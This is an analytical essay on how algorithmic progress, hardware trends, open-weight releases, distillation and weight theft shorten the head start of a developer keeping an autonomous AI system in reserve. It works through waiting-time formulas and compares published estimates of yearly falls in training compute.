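# How algorithmic progress and open-weight models shorten the head start of a developer that holds autonomous AI in reserve

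## Latency, head starts and the ways rivals catch up

An autonomous AI system pursues long, multi-step tasks with little human direction. A company or government that can build one may keep it in reserve and deploy bounded tools instead, such as a coding assistant that stops for approval after each change. An actor that does this is a hedger. It avoids the risks of running the autonomous system and bets that it can switch the system on before any rival can build an equivalent.

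The terms "latency" and "hedging" come from nuclear strategy. Levite, a scholar of proliferation, identified "nuclear hedging" as a national strategy that lies between pursuing the bomb and rolling a programme back. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, Levite and Dalton (2026) tried to distinguish terms that the nuclear literature often treats as synonyms. They define latency as the unintended build-up of weapons-relevant skill and equipment inside a peaceful programme, and hedging as the deliberate creation of an option to build a weapon. A threshold state has developed that option far enough to have a device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build one. States have used such options as leverage. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* opens with a Yugoslav general who warned in 1977 that an attack would push his country to build nuclear weapons.

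In AI, latency has a looser meaning. It is the ability to quickly field a capability one has not yet fielded, whether or not that ability is intentional. A "hedger" is a developer that maintains it deliberately. Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, recommend "AI latency" to Europe in roughly this sense. They want European states to be able to build a "good enough" model quickly if a crisis cuts off their access to American or Chinese ones.

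### Counting the head start

Activation time is how long the hedger needs to go from latent capability to working deployment. It might be days, if a finished model sits on a server next to idle chips, or many months, if the hedger has only a recipe and a data centre. Build time is how long a rival needs, from today, to field the same capability by its fastest route. The head start is the difference between them:

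head start = build time − activation time

In an invented example, a hedger needs three months to finish and a rival needs two years, so on 1 January 2027 the head start is 21 months. Neither begins. In June an unrelated company releases a strong open-weight model, and the rival works out that it could now finish in eight months. On 1 July the head start is five months, even though the hedger has changed nothing.

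| | If both start on 1 January 2027 | If both start on 1 July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation time | 3 months | 3 months |
| Hedger's system at work | 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| Build time | 24 months | 8 months |
| Rival's system at work | 1 January 2029 | 1 March 2028 |
| Head start | 21 months | 5 months |

The developer has lost sixteen months of head start in six months of waiting. If the rival had been quietly building since January, its own work would account for six of those sixteen months and the release for the other ten.

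A rival's build time is the time its fastest route takes, so slowing only the other routes does not lengthen a head start. A government that blocks chip sales slows only the routes that need a lot of chips. If the rival's fastest route is to download an open-weight model and do modest further training, blocking sales leaves the head start unchanged.

The subtraction also assumes that the hedger begins activating as soon as the rival begins building. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause agreement between a leading country and a follower. Gan defines the time left to answer a secret advance in nearly the same way, as the follower's catch-up time minus the leader's delay in restarting. But the leader must first detect the advance. In one of Gan's worked cases, the follower draws level after 8.61 months and the leader detects the breach after ten, so even instant activation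 would come too late. Politics can add to the delay. Ward-Jackson and McBride want European governments to agree beforehand on what counts as a trigger, because they expect paralysis otherwise.

### What a rival has to build

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts to improve the model's outputs. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that this takes. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a series of stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers make it useful by fine-tuning it on examples from the field they care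 about and by applying reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass an automated check, such as code that passes its tests. The report rates post-training as moderately compute-intensive and very labour-intensive.

An agent also needs scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it plan ahead, pursue a goal and act on a computer instead of only returning text.

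According to Bengio and colleagues, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running one is far cheaper. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors, while running it takes a few. Downloads matter so much because of this gap. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) uses the term "open-weight" only for models whose parameters anyone can download, modify and fine-tune, whereas users reach a closed model only through its developer's service. A rival that starts from an open-weight model gets the product of pre-training without paying for it, but still has to do its own post-training, write or borrow the scaffolding, and find enough chips to run the result.

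A rival that downloads an open-weight model and needs only to adapt it lightly probably does skip the most expensive step, as people usually say, but one commercial case suggests that this is not a general rule. Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, built its coding agent Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor first continued the pretraining on data heavy in code, then ran large-scale reinforcement learning in a close imitation of the editor where the agent would work. Its successor, Composer 2.5, started from the same model and came third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, so the route works. But a newsletter, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), puts Cursor's own training at 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute. If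 that figure is right, Cursor used between five and six times as much compute as Moonshot had used to train the base model.

Downloading a base model still spared Cursor the data collection, the failed runs and the wait involved in making one, and those may affect build time more than the computation does. The quality of the base model also seems to affect the final result, since Rush reports that lower error in pretraining led to better performance after reinforcement learning. Bengio and colleagues observe that capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. If that continues, a base model alone will provide a smaller share of what a rival needs to build an autonomous agent. A developer that releases its weights after agent training also gives rivals the benefit of that training.

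### Routes to a shorter build time

Cheaper chips are the most straightforward way for rivals to catch up. When the price of computation falls, a fixed budget pays for a larger training run, so a rival can afford a run that was too expensive last year. Rivals can also catch up by getting access to more chips. Barnett notes that most AI computing power still sits in relatively few large data centres, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, and smuggling adds to the lawful supply. Distributed training, which splits one run across many small clusters, would make scattered chips more useful. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare chips to uranium and want states to know where the high-end ones are.

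Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. The estimates that Barnett collects run from threefold to sixtyfold a year. This saving multiplies with the saving from cheaper operations. If each operation costs half as much and a third as many are needed, the same capability costs a sixth as much. Better algorithms let more actors reach a given capability (the access effect), but they also let the leader do more with its own budget (the performance effect). A developer can try to keep its methods secret, though how much this helps is unsettled. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)*, which borrows the nuclear term "breakout time" for a comparable interval, lists the effect of secrecy among its open research questions.

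Better chips and algorithms lower the cost gradually, while releasing a model's weights lowers it for everyone at once. The largest open models are about one terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive, and Barnett classifies the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

A rival can distil a model without access to its weights. The rival puts questions to a stronger "teacher" model, collects the answers and trains its own "student" on them. Bengio and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used reasoning outputs from its R1 model to fine-tune others, reportedly for about $10,000 in the case of DeepSeek-V3, excluding pre-training. Keeping a system in reserve gives some protection, since outsiders cannot distil a model that never answers them. But the hedger's bounded tools do answer outsiders, as do other developers' products. If the same underlying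 model powers both the tools and the reserve, those answers may already contain much of what makes the reserve competent.

A rival can also catch up by stealing the reserved system's weights. Weights are files, and ordinary training leaves many copies of them on many chips and in saved checkpoints. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of a model an unsolved problem. A rival that steals the weights and has the chips to run them needs about as long to deploy the system as the hedger does, so the head start falls to roughly zero, possibly without the hedger's knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the security of weights as a matter of nonproliferation and count insiders among the threats. A hedger could reduce the risk of theft by storing no finished weights and keeping only the means to train them, but activation would then take longer.

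These routes also reinforce one another. A rival can build on a model that can do AI research, and can also run it to look for better algorithms. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that with such systems, breakout times may be very short even where compute is limited. Ward-Jackson and McBride's programme for Europe relies on distilling capable models and adapting open-weight ones, so the routes that shorten an existing head start are also how new hedgers would acquire their own latency.

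### A moving frontier and a fixed capability

A leader can stay six months ahead of a follower and still hold each new capability exclusively for only six months. Suppose the leader reaches capability X in January, Y in July and Z the following January, and the follower reaches each of them six months later. The leader keeps its six-month lead at the frontier, but in July it permanently loses exclusive possession of X, whatever it achieves later.

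The hedger's reserve is a fixed capability, so its head start lasts only until someone else can field an equivalent system. A steady lead at the frontier does not postpone that date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* puts open-weight models only several months behind the closed frontier. That lag measures when a comparable model becomes available for download, which is different from the head start. A rival may need further months to turn the model into a working agent, which would lengthen the head start, while the time the hedger needs to activate its reserve shortens it.

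In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that halts. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning knowledge that spreads from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows. A hedger that halts therefore keeps its lead for longer than the initial lag implies, provided the follower has no other developer to learn from. Where other developers keep advancing the frontier and publishing weights, the follower can continue to draw on their new ideas.

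If both countries pause, the capability gap stays fixed but installed compute keeps growing (Gan assumes that it doubles every six months), so a follower that breaks the pause later closes the gap faster. Its catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two. These figures are illustrative and do not estimate any real country's position. Gan sets the restart delay to zero in the example. With the three-month activation time from the timeline above, the head start falls from 9 months to 5.61 after a year and 2.74 after two. Over the two years, catch-up time roughly halves but the head start shrinks by about 70%, because the hedger's activation time stays the same.

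The hedger has to ask whether its head start shrinks while the autonomous system is held in reserve, how fast, and to what level. The head start could fall to zero once anyone can download a model that does the same work. It could also level off above zero if the hedger keeps improving its reserve in private and stays ahead of whatever others release. The hedger would then still lead at the frontier, but others would also have systems like the one it first set aside.

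## Theoretical models of how a head start shrinks

Cheaper training helps the hedger as well as its rivals, so it is not obvious that its head start should shrink. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) examines an early version of this problem. It considers the intuition that data-rich companies would lose their advantage if machine-learning systems needed less data, and concludes that this is only partly right. The terms "access effect" and "performance effect" come from this paper, where they describe gains in data efficiency. If all actors use the same algorithms and nobody's data changes, their ranking stays the same.

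Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, applied both effects to computing power, and they credit Tucker and colleagues with many of the ideas. Their model has two steps. A developer's money buys a number of operations, which depends on the price-performance of hardware (f_h). Those operations then produce a level of performance, which depends on the quality of the algorithms (f_a). For an investment i, performance is

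p = f_a(f_h(i))

Pilz and colleagues use "compute efficiency" to mean the performance a developer gets for a given investment. It rises as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, which has two effects. The access effect is that the same performance costs less to reach. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a developer who still had $1,000 to spend in 2021 could train a better model.

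They illustrate the consequences with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At the start, none of them can train a model with "Capability X", which appears once performance passes a threshold. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to train one, followed by the company and eventually the individual. By then the large investor has a considerably better model, so new capabilities keep appearing first among those who spend the most, even as older ones spread.

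Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains, and that actors can use only models they trained themselves. They then relax all three assumptions. The leader benefits because large investors have raised their spending much faster than others and increasingly keep their methods to themselves. OpenAI, for example, published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Followers benefit, however, when they can use models that others trained.

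A performance ceiling also helps followers catch up. Software that reads handwritten digits has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader in that field can barely improve further, and others can match it.

In one case in the paper, which is very close to the hedger's, a developer correctly judges that its model is uncontrollable and declines to deploy it. The ability to build such a model spreads anyway, because training gets cheaper regardless of the developer's restraint. In a shorter companion piece, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the interval before many others can reproduce a capability the "critical period". They expect it to be short but do not estimate its length.

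### How long a rival waits to train its own model

A length follows if every rate of improvement is constant. Let C* be the compute that it takes today to train a model with the reserved capability, and C_r the compute that the rival can afford today. Three yearly factors change these amounts:

- g, the factor by which algorithmic progress divides the compute needed
- h, the factor by which a dollar buys more compute
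- b, the factor by which the rival's budget grows

After t years the capability takes C*/g^t, and the rival can afford C_r × (h × b)^t. The rival's wait, W, ends when these are equal:

C_r × (h × b)^W = C*/g^W

Moving the growth factors to one side gives (g × h × b)^W = C*/C_r. Taking logarithms gives the waiting time:

W = ln(C*/C_r) / (ln g + ln h + ln b)

Suppose the rival can afford a hundredth of the compute it needs and its budget is flat, so b = 1. With g = 3 and h = 1.4, the wait is 4.61/1.44, or about 3.2 years. Over that time, the compute needed falls about 34-fold and the same budget buys 2.9 times as much compute, which together make up the factor of 100.

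The wait is sensitive to g, the yearly algorithmic gain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) puts this gain at twofold to sixfold, which would make the wait 4.5 years at the low end and 2.2 years at the high end. The hardware factor matters less. With the value of 1.3 from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the wait is 3.4 years.

Because of the logarithm, very large differences in compute turn into modest differences in time. A rival with a thousandth of the compute waits 4.8 years, only 1.6 years longer than a rival with a hundredth. A government that halves a rival's compute without affecting its later growth adds just under six months to the wait. Growth in the rival's budget has a larger effect. If the rival in the worked case doubles its spending every year, it waits 2.2 years instead of 3.2.

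The same arithmetic gives dates for the three actors in the example from Pilz and colleagues. Suppose capability X takes 100 units of compute today, a harder capability Y takes 1,000, and all budgets stay flat.

| Compute affordable today | Can train X | Can train Y |
|---|---|---|
| Large investor: 100 units | Now | In 1.6 years |
| Company: 10 units | In 1.6 years | In 3.2 years |
| Individual: 1 unit | In 3.2 years | In 4.8 years |

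The large investor is 1.6 years ahead of the company on both X and Y, so its lead at the frontier stays constant even as it loses exclusive access to X. A hedger that retrains its reserve each year on the same budget benefits from the same g and h as its rivals, so a rival with a hundredth of its compute is always 3.2 years behind the newest version.

One questionable assumption in the formula is that the rival's methods are as good as the hedger's. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance, which leaves little room for secret methods. Among smaller models, though, some developers were up to 61 times as compute-efficient as others.

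The second finding is probably more relevant to a hedger, because a rival trying to reach a fixed capability on a limited budget is trying to build a small, efficient model. If the rival's methods need ten times as much compute as the hedger's, C* is ten times larger for the rival, which then waits 1.6 years longer. Some efficiency gains may also work only at large scale, which would lower g for a small developer.

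The other doubtful assumption is that g stays the same whatever the hedger does. In Gan's calibration, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge that diffuses from the leader, so if the hedger is the main source of new ideas, halting lowers g for its rivals. Catch-up time also depends on the follower's own compute. A follower with the same six-month lag but as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

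### Build time when there are several routes

W is the wait until the rival can afford the training run. The rival then has to carry out the run and the post-training. If that takes six months, training its own model takes the rival about 3.7 years in the worked case, including the wait. A hedger with an activation time of three months then has a head start of roughly three and a half years, if the rival has no faster route.

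The rival will take whichever route is shortest:

build time = min(own training, adapting released weights, distillation, theft, …)

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) uses the same structure in a model of whether developers should release weights. Within a single route, the durations of sequential tasks add up, while parallel tasks take as long as the slowest of them. If a developer releases adequate weights, the rival's remaining time is the shorter of the lag before it can use them effectively and the time on its best other route.

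A release therefore lets the rival skip the 3.7-year route. If an unrelated developer publishes a suitable model and the rival needs eight months to turn it into a working agent, the rival's build time drops from 3.7 years to eight months on the day of the release. If adaptation takes three months, the head start is zero. If it takes one month, the head start is minus two months, meaning that the rival would field its system two months before the hedger if both decided to go ahead on the same day.

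The head start turns negative whenever the rival's fastest route is shorter than the hedger's activation time. Falling training costs alone do not necessarily cause this. Once the rival can afford the run, W is zero and cannot fall further, but the rival still needs six months to train, so a hedger that activates in three months keeps a three-month head start. Falling costs would make the head start negative only if the hedger took longer to activate than the rival took to train. This could happen if the hedger has stored only a recipe and must do its own training run, or if it must finish long safety tests before it switches the system on. A hedger in that position is especially vulnerable to weight releases, since the rival starts from a finished base model and the hedger does not.

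Commey treats the time each route takes as random, which means that estimating build time from the most likely route alone gives too long an estimate. Suppose three independent routes have average waits of three, four and six years, and each has a constant chance of succeeding in any month. The yearly rates add up to 0.75 (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/6), so the average wait until the first success is 1.3 years, less than half the average for the best single route. Several unlikely routes can therefore together shorten a head start considerably.

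Commey acknowledges that independence is a strong assumption. A published algorithmic breakthrough would speed up several routes at once. A constant chance of success also implies that a rival is no closer after two years of waiting than at the start. That may describe leaks and thefts fairly well, but it doesn't fit training costs, which fall steadily.

Commey mainly argues that withholding a model delays only actors who lack other routes to it. A state agency may be able to steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through intermediaries, while a small company can do little except wait for a release. A hedger therefore has a separate head start over each rival, and its head start over a well-resourced state may be much shorter than the average.

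### Whether modest models converge on the best

Pilz and colleagues expect the leader to stay ahead at the frontier unless it meets a ceiling. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue instead in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the frontier gap eventually closes, even if the leader's spending grows exponentially. Their "meek" models are those trained or run on a limited budget.

The argument rests on a scaling law, an empirical relationship between training compute C and loss L. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better:

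L = A × C^(−α) + L₀

No amount of compute can bring the loss below L₀. Gundlach and colleagues use α = 0.155, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above L₀. A further tenfold increase therefore lowers the loss by less for a developer that has already used more compute.

They then compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from better hardware (a factor of 1.4 a year) and better algorithms (2.8). The modest developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold. The difference in loss after t years is

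A × (3.9^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × (14^t × C₀)^(−α)

where C₀ is the compute that both start with. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the difference between them must too. It first rises, because the leader improves faster, and then falls, because the leader runs out of loss to remove. With these values the gap peaks after about 3.3 years at 0.20. After ten years it is 0.09 and after twenty it is 0.01, although by the tenth year the leader is spending some 340,000 times as much as its rival. The timing depends heavily on α. With an older estimate of 0.057, the peak comes after about ten years.

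The gap closes faster for someone who only wants to run a model, not train one. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of running a model of a given effective size falls ninefold a year, the slowest rate among the estimates they consulted. At that rate, a fixed budget is soon enough to run the largest model available.

Their own data partly support the theory. The best scores among models in a fixed price range approached the best scores overall, but when they used model size as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap appeared to stay constant or even grow. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) adds that developers improve most in the capabilities where they lag. Diminishing returns would explain that pattern, but the analysis cannot establish that they cause it.

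The argument also holds only if both developers train on the same distribution of text, efficiency gains reach everyone, and loss tracks something people care about. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it applies to models that learn from reinforcement learning or AI-generated data, since such models can acquire skills that human text does not contain. This is a serious reservation for autonomous AI because developers rely on reinforcement learning to make agents. Gundlach and colleagues also note that a small difference in loss can hide a large difference in ability. For example, very few words in a large body of text depend on arithmetic, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict them.

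*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, narrows the claim. It shows that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper bound, such as the percentage of test questions that a model answers correctly. On a measure without an upper bound, the gap closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly with compute C (more slowly than log log C). A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Time horizon has no upper bound and grows much faster than log log C, so the leader's advantage on this measure keeps growing.

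Both results can come from the same pair of models. If a task consists of many independent steps, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of finishing one of 693 steps. Raising the success rate per step by less than one percentage point therefore makes the feasible task ten times as long. Tucker and colleagues made the same point in 2020, warning that the value of better performance may not be capped even when the performance score is.

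Even in the unbounded case, a hedger's head start eventually ends, because its reserve is a fixed capability that other developers can reach. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that a developer on a fixed budget follows the frontier's path at about 55% of the frontier's speed. Such a developer needs 3.6 years to reach what the frontier reaches in two, and 9.1 years to reach what the frontier reaches in five, so the delay grows from 1.6 years to 4.1.

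The waiting-time formula gives the same figures. They assume the leader's spending triples each year, so after two years the rival has a ninth of the leader's compute. With their values of 2.8 for algorithms and 1.36 for hardware, the waiting time W is 1.6 years. Considering this effect alone, a hedger gets a longer head start if it has outspent its rivals for longer before it sets its system aside. Fogelson and colleagues similarly conclude that when a capability depends on crossing a fixed threshold, export controls on chips delay a rival but do not stop it.

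### Whether efficiency gains raise the leader's spending

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, argues that more efficient training leads developers to buy more chips. Many commentators had predicted the opposite after DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models. If they were right, cheaper training would narrow the gap in spending as well as the gap in capability. Epoch AI argues that a more efficient algorithm raises the performance a developer can expect from a very large training run, which makes the run a better investment. Customers can also afford more and better AI services, and where these replace human labour, total demand for compute may rise even though each service costs less.

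This depends on the kind of efficiency gain. The main innovations in V3 should also work at larger scales than anyone has tried, so leaders have a reason to spend more. Distillation mostly produces an access effect and offers the leader much less.

Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold during a period of rapid algorithmic progress. This refutes the idea that efficiency always reduces spending, but it does not show how much of the increase efficiency caused. The reply also describes how US spending on computers grew to about 1% of GDP by 2000 while prices collapsed, then declined as a share of the economy once the market was saturated. AI spending could follow the same course if demand for chatbots saturates and no larger use appears. Epoch AI's piece predicts otherwise because AI that can replace workers across the economy would have a far larger market than computers did.

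Higher spending by the leader would weaken the case for convergence at the frontier, but it would not lengthen the wait for a capability already in reserve, because the formula for W does not include the leader's later spending. It could shorten the rival's build time if a developer that responds to better algorithms with larger training runs also publishes its weights, since the rival would then benefit from that spending without matching it.

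## Statistical estimates of falling training compute

The waiting-time formula depends heavily on g, the yearly algorithmic gain, so Barnett's range of threefold to sixtyfold leaves the wait very uncertain. At sixtyfold, the 3.2-year wait in the worked case shrinks to about one year.

Nobody observes g directly, because developers rarely retrain last year's model to see how much less compute it now needs. They train new models instead, usually with both more compute and better methods. Researchers therefore collect data on released models (a capability score, the training compute and the release date) and fit an equation that separates the effect of compute from the effect of time. They count any improvement that the extra compute does not explain as algorithmic progress, which can therefore include better training data as well as better algorithms.

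### The 2024 estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) produced the standard early estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two text datasets, WikiText and Penn Treebank, and measured capability by how well a model predicted the next word. They fitted a scaling law in which a given number of parameters and a given amount of training text count for more each year, then calculated how much less compute was needed to reach a fixed prediction error. The compute required halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to a 2.8-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Growth in compute contributed more to the improvement over this period than algorithms did.

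*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar figures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. *Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, estimated about threefold from open models, after dividing out the fall in hardware prices. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei's figure is a guess and *Price of Progress* starts from the cost of running models, not training them.

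The 2024 estimate is now mostly of historical interest. Its data end before developers began releasing reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. It also measures progress by next-word prediction, which misses most of what post-training adds.

### A common scale for capability

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so no single test covers a long enough period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that model m's score on benchmark b follows

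score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b sets how steeply scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models and benchmarks that link them. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

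The next step relates capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the capability that extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. If an old and a new model have the same capability, the two right-hand sides are equal, and rearranging them gives the saving:

F_old / F_new = e^(Δb/k)

Estimating k requires models that share a training recipe but differ in compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues had enough data for three such families, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The central estimate is therefore that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year, which is e^(0.297/0.168).

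The estimate is sensitive to k because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The LLaMA 2 family alone implies that training compute falls fourfold each year, the original LLaMA fivefold and LLaMA 3.1 twentyfold. With statistical error included, the annual reduction factor ranges from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but see no strong reason to exclude it.

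Estimating k from every model with known compute, rather than only within families, lowers the result to 2.7-fold. A single regression on both compute and date raises it to about 20-fold. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so it is hard to tell from the data how much each contributed.

The same fit puts the performance effect at about 0.3 capability units a year with training compute held constant. Ho, Denain and colleagues also found that their scale predicts a model's time horizon fairly well, and by their conversion, a gain of 0.3 units roughly triples that horizon. A hedger that retrained its reserve each year with the same compute could therefore expect each new version to handle tasks about three times as long as the last one could, provided that the hedger keeps up with the frontier's methods and that the conversion, which was fitted to models from 2025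 and earlier, still holds.

### Matching an old model with less compute

As a more direct check, Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for later models that reached an old score with less compute. They found the first model within a band of capability 0.3 units wide, then picked out each later model in the band that used less compute than any before it, and fitted a line through them. Across ten overlapping bands, the yearly reduction in compute ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold.

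They rightly consider this method less reliable than the regression. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is a 244-million-fold improvement. The bands are also too wide. With k at 0.168, a difference of 0.3 units corresponds to about six times the compute, so a model at the bottom of a band could seem six times as efficient as one at the top without any improvement in training methods.

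The direct check is noisy, but it is closer to the hedger's problem than the regression on frontier models is, because the rival wants to reach a fixed capability as cheaply as possible. Scher (2025) calls this kind of progress "catch-up" in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, the source of the top of Barnett's range. Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each of several capability levels, fitted a line through those that set a new low for training compute. The median slope was about sixteenfold a year. An average weighted by Scher's own judgement of each level was about sixtyfold, nearly four times the median from the same data.

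The last column of the table applies each rate to the same worked case, a rival with a hundredth of the compute it needs.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Rival's wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, next-word prediction | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 3.4 years |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most capable models | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 2.2 years |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct matches (median) | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 1.7 years |
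| Scher, median | 16-fold | 3 months | 1.5 years |
| Scher, weighted average | 60-fold | 2 months | 1.0 year |

### Why the estimates differ so much

Researchers disagree partly because they mean different things by capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has published figures comparing pretraining loss with capability scores. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability tests but had almost the same pretraining loss, so someone who measured progress by loss would see almost none. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

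Progress in loss can also outpace progress in capability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, with no comparable acceleration in measures of capability. Task-based scores seem the better guide for autonomous AI, since agents get many of their skills after pretraining.

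The estimate also depends on which models are included in the trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues got their sixfold estimate by following the most capable models. When they followed the models with the highest b at each date, whatever their size, the estimate rose to about ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40. A trend through record-setting models is generally steeper than a typical developer's progress, so it tends to overstate how fast the average company improves. But a developer that holds autonomous AI in reserve and has many potential rivals has to worry about the most efficient of them.

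A developer that is catching up also has two advantages that the first developer lacked: it knows that the capability is achievable, and it may be able to train on a stronger model's outputs. Estimates usually count only the compute in the final training run, so a model distilled from a stronger "teacher" model appears to need little compute because the teacher's training is left out. Leaving it out is correct when estimating how much compute a rival needs, as long as the rival has access to a teacher.

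There is little evidence that distillation explains much of the range, though one would expect it to. Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis, and including them lowered the estimate only from about sixfold to about fivefold. However, their labels for which models are distilled are uncertain, because companies often do not disclose what they trained on.

Better data may matter more than better models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of published recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They attribute a 12-fold efficiency gain to data and a 3.7-fold gain to the models themselves. Over six years, the model gain averages about 1.2-fold a year, and including data raises the total to 1.9-fold a year. A rival can download a public dataset about as easily as it can read a paper,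 so g should include both gains when estimating a head start.

The rate may also depend on scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in which one technique improves efficiency by 10% in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. Davidson lists Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) among several pieces that discuss such effects. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) concludes that the largest historical advances needed a lot of compute to show their value.

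The Rosetta Stone equation assumes that b improves equally at every scale, and Ho, Denain and colleagues did not have enough data to test this. If Josephson is right, a trend fitted to very large models will overstate how quickly the compute a small rival needs will fall. This bias shrinks as the rival's training runs get larger.

Nobody has reconciled all these choices in a single analysis. For a hedger's rival, an estimate between sixfold and sixteenfold seems more defensible than either end of the published range. The threefold estimate comes mostly from older data and a measure that leaves out post-training, while the sixtyfold estimate depends on a particular weighting of noisy slopes. The wait is 2.2 years at sixfold and 1.5 years at sixteenfold. Barnett cites the 2024 study, Scher and Ho (2026) to conclude that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably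 have to restrict some research as well as chips, a conclusion that holds across the whole published range.

### Anthropic's training compute in 2026

Almost all these estimates have a weakness in their data, because leading companies seldom publish their training compute and researchers have to use outside estimates. Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, though he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

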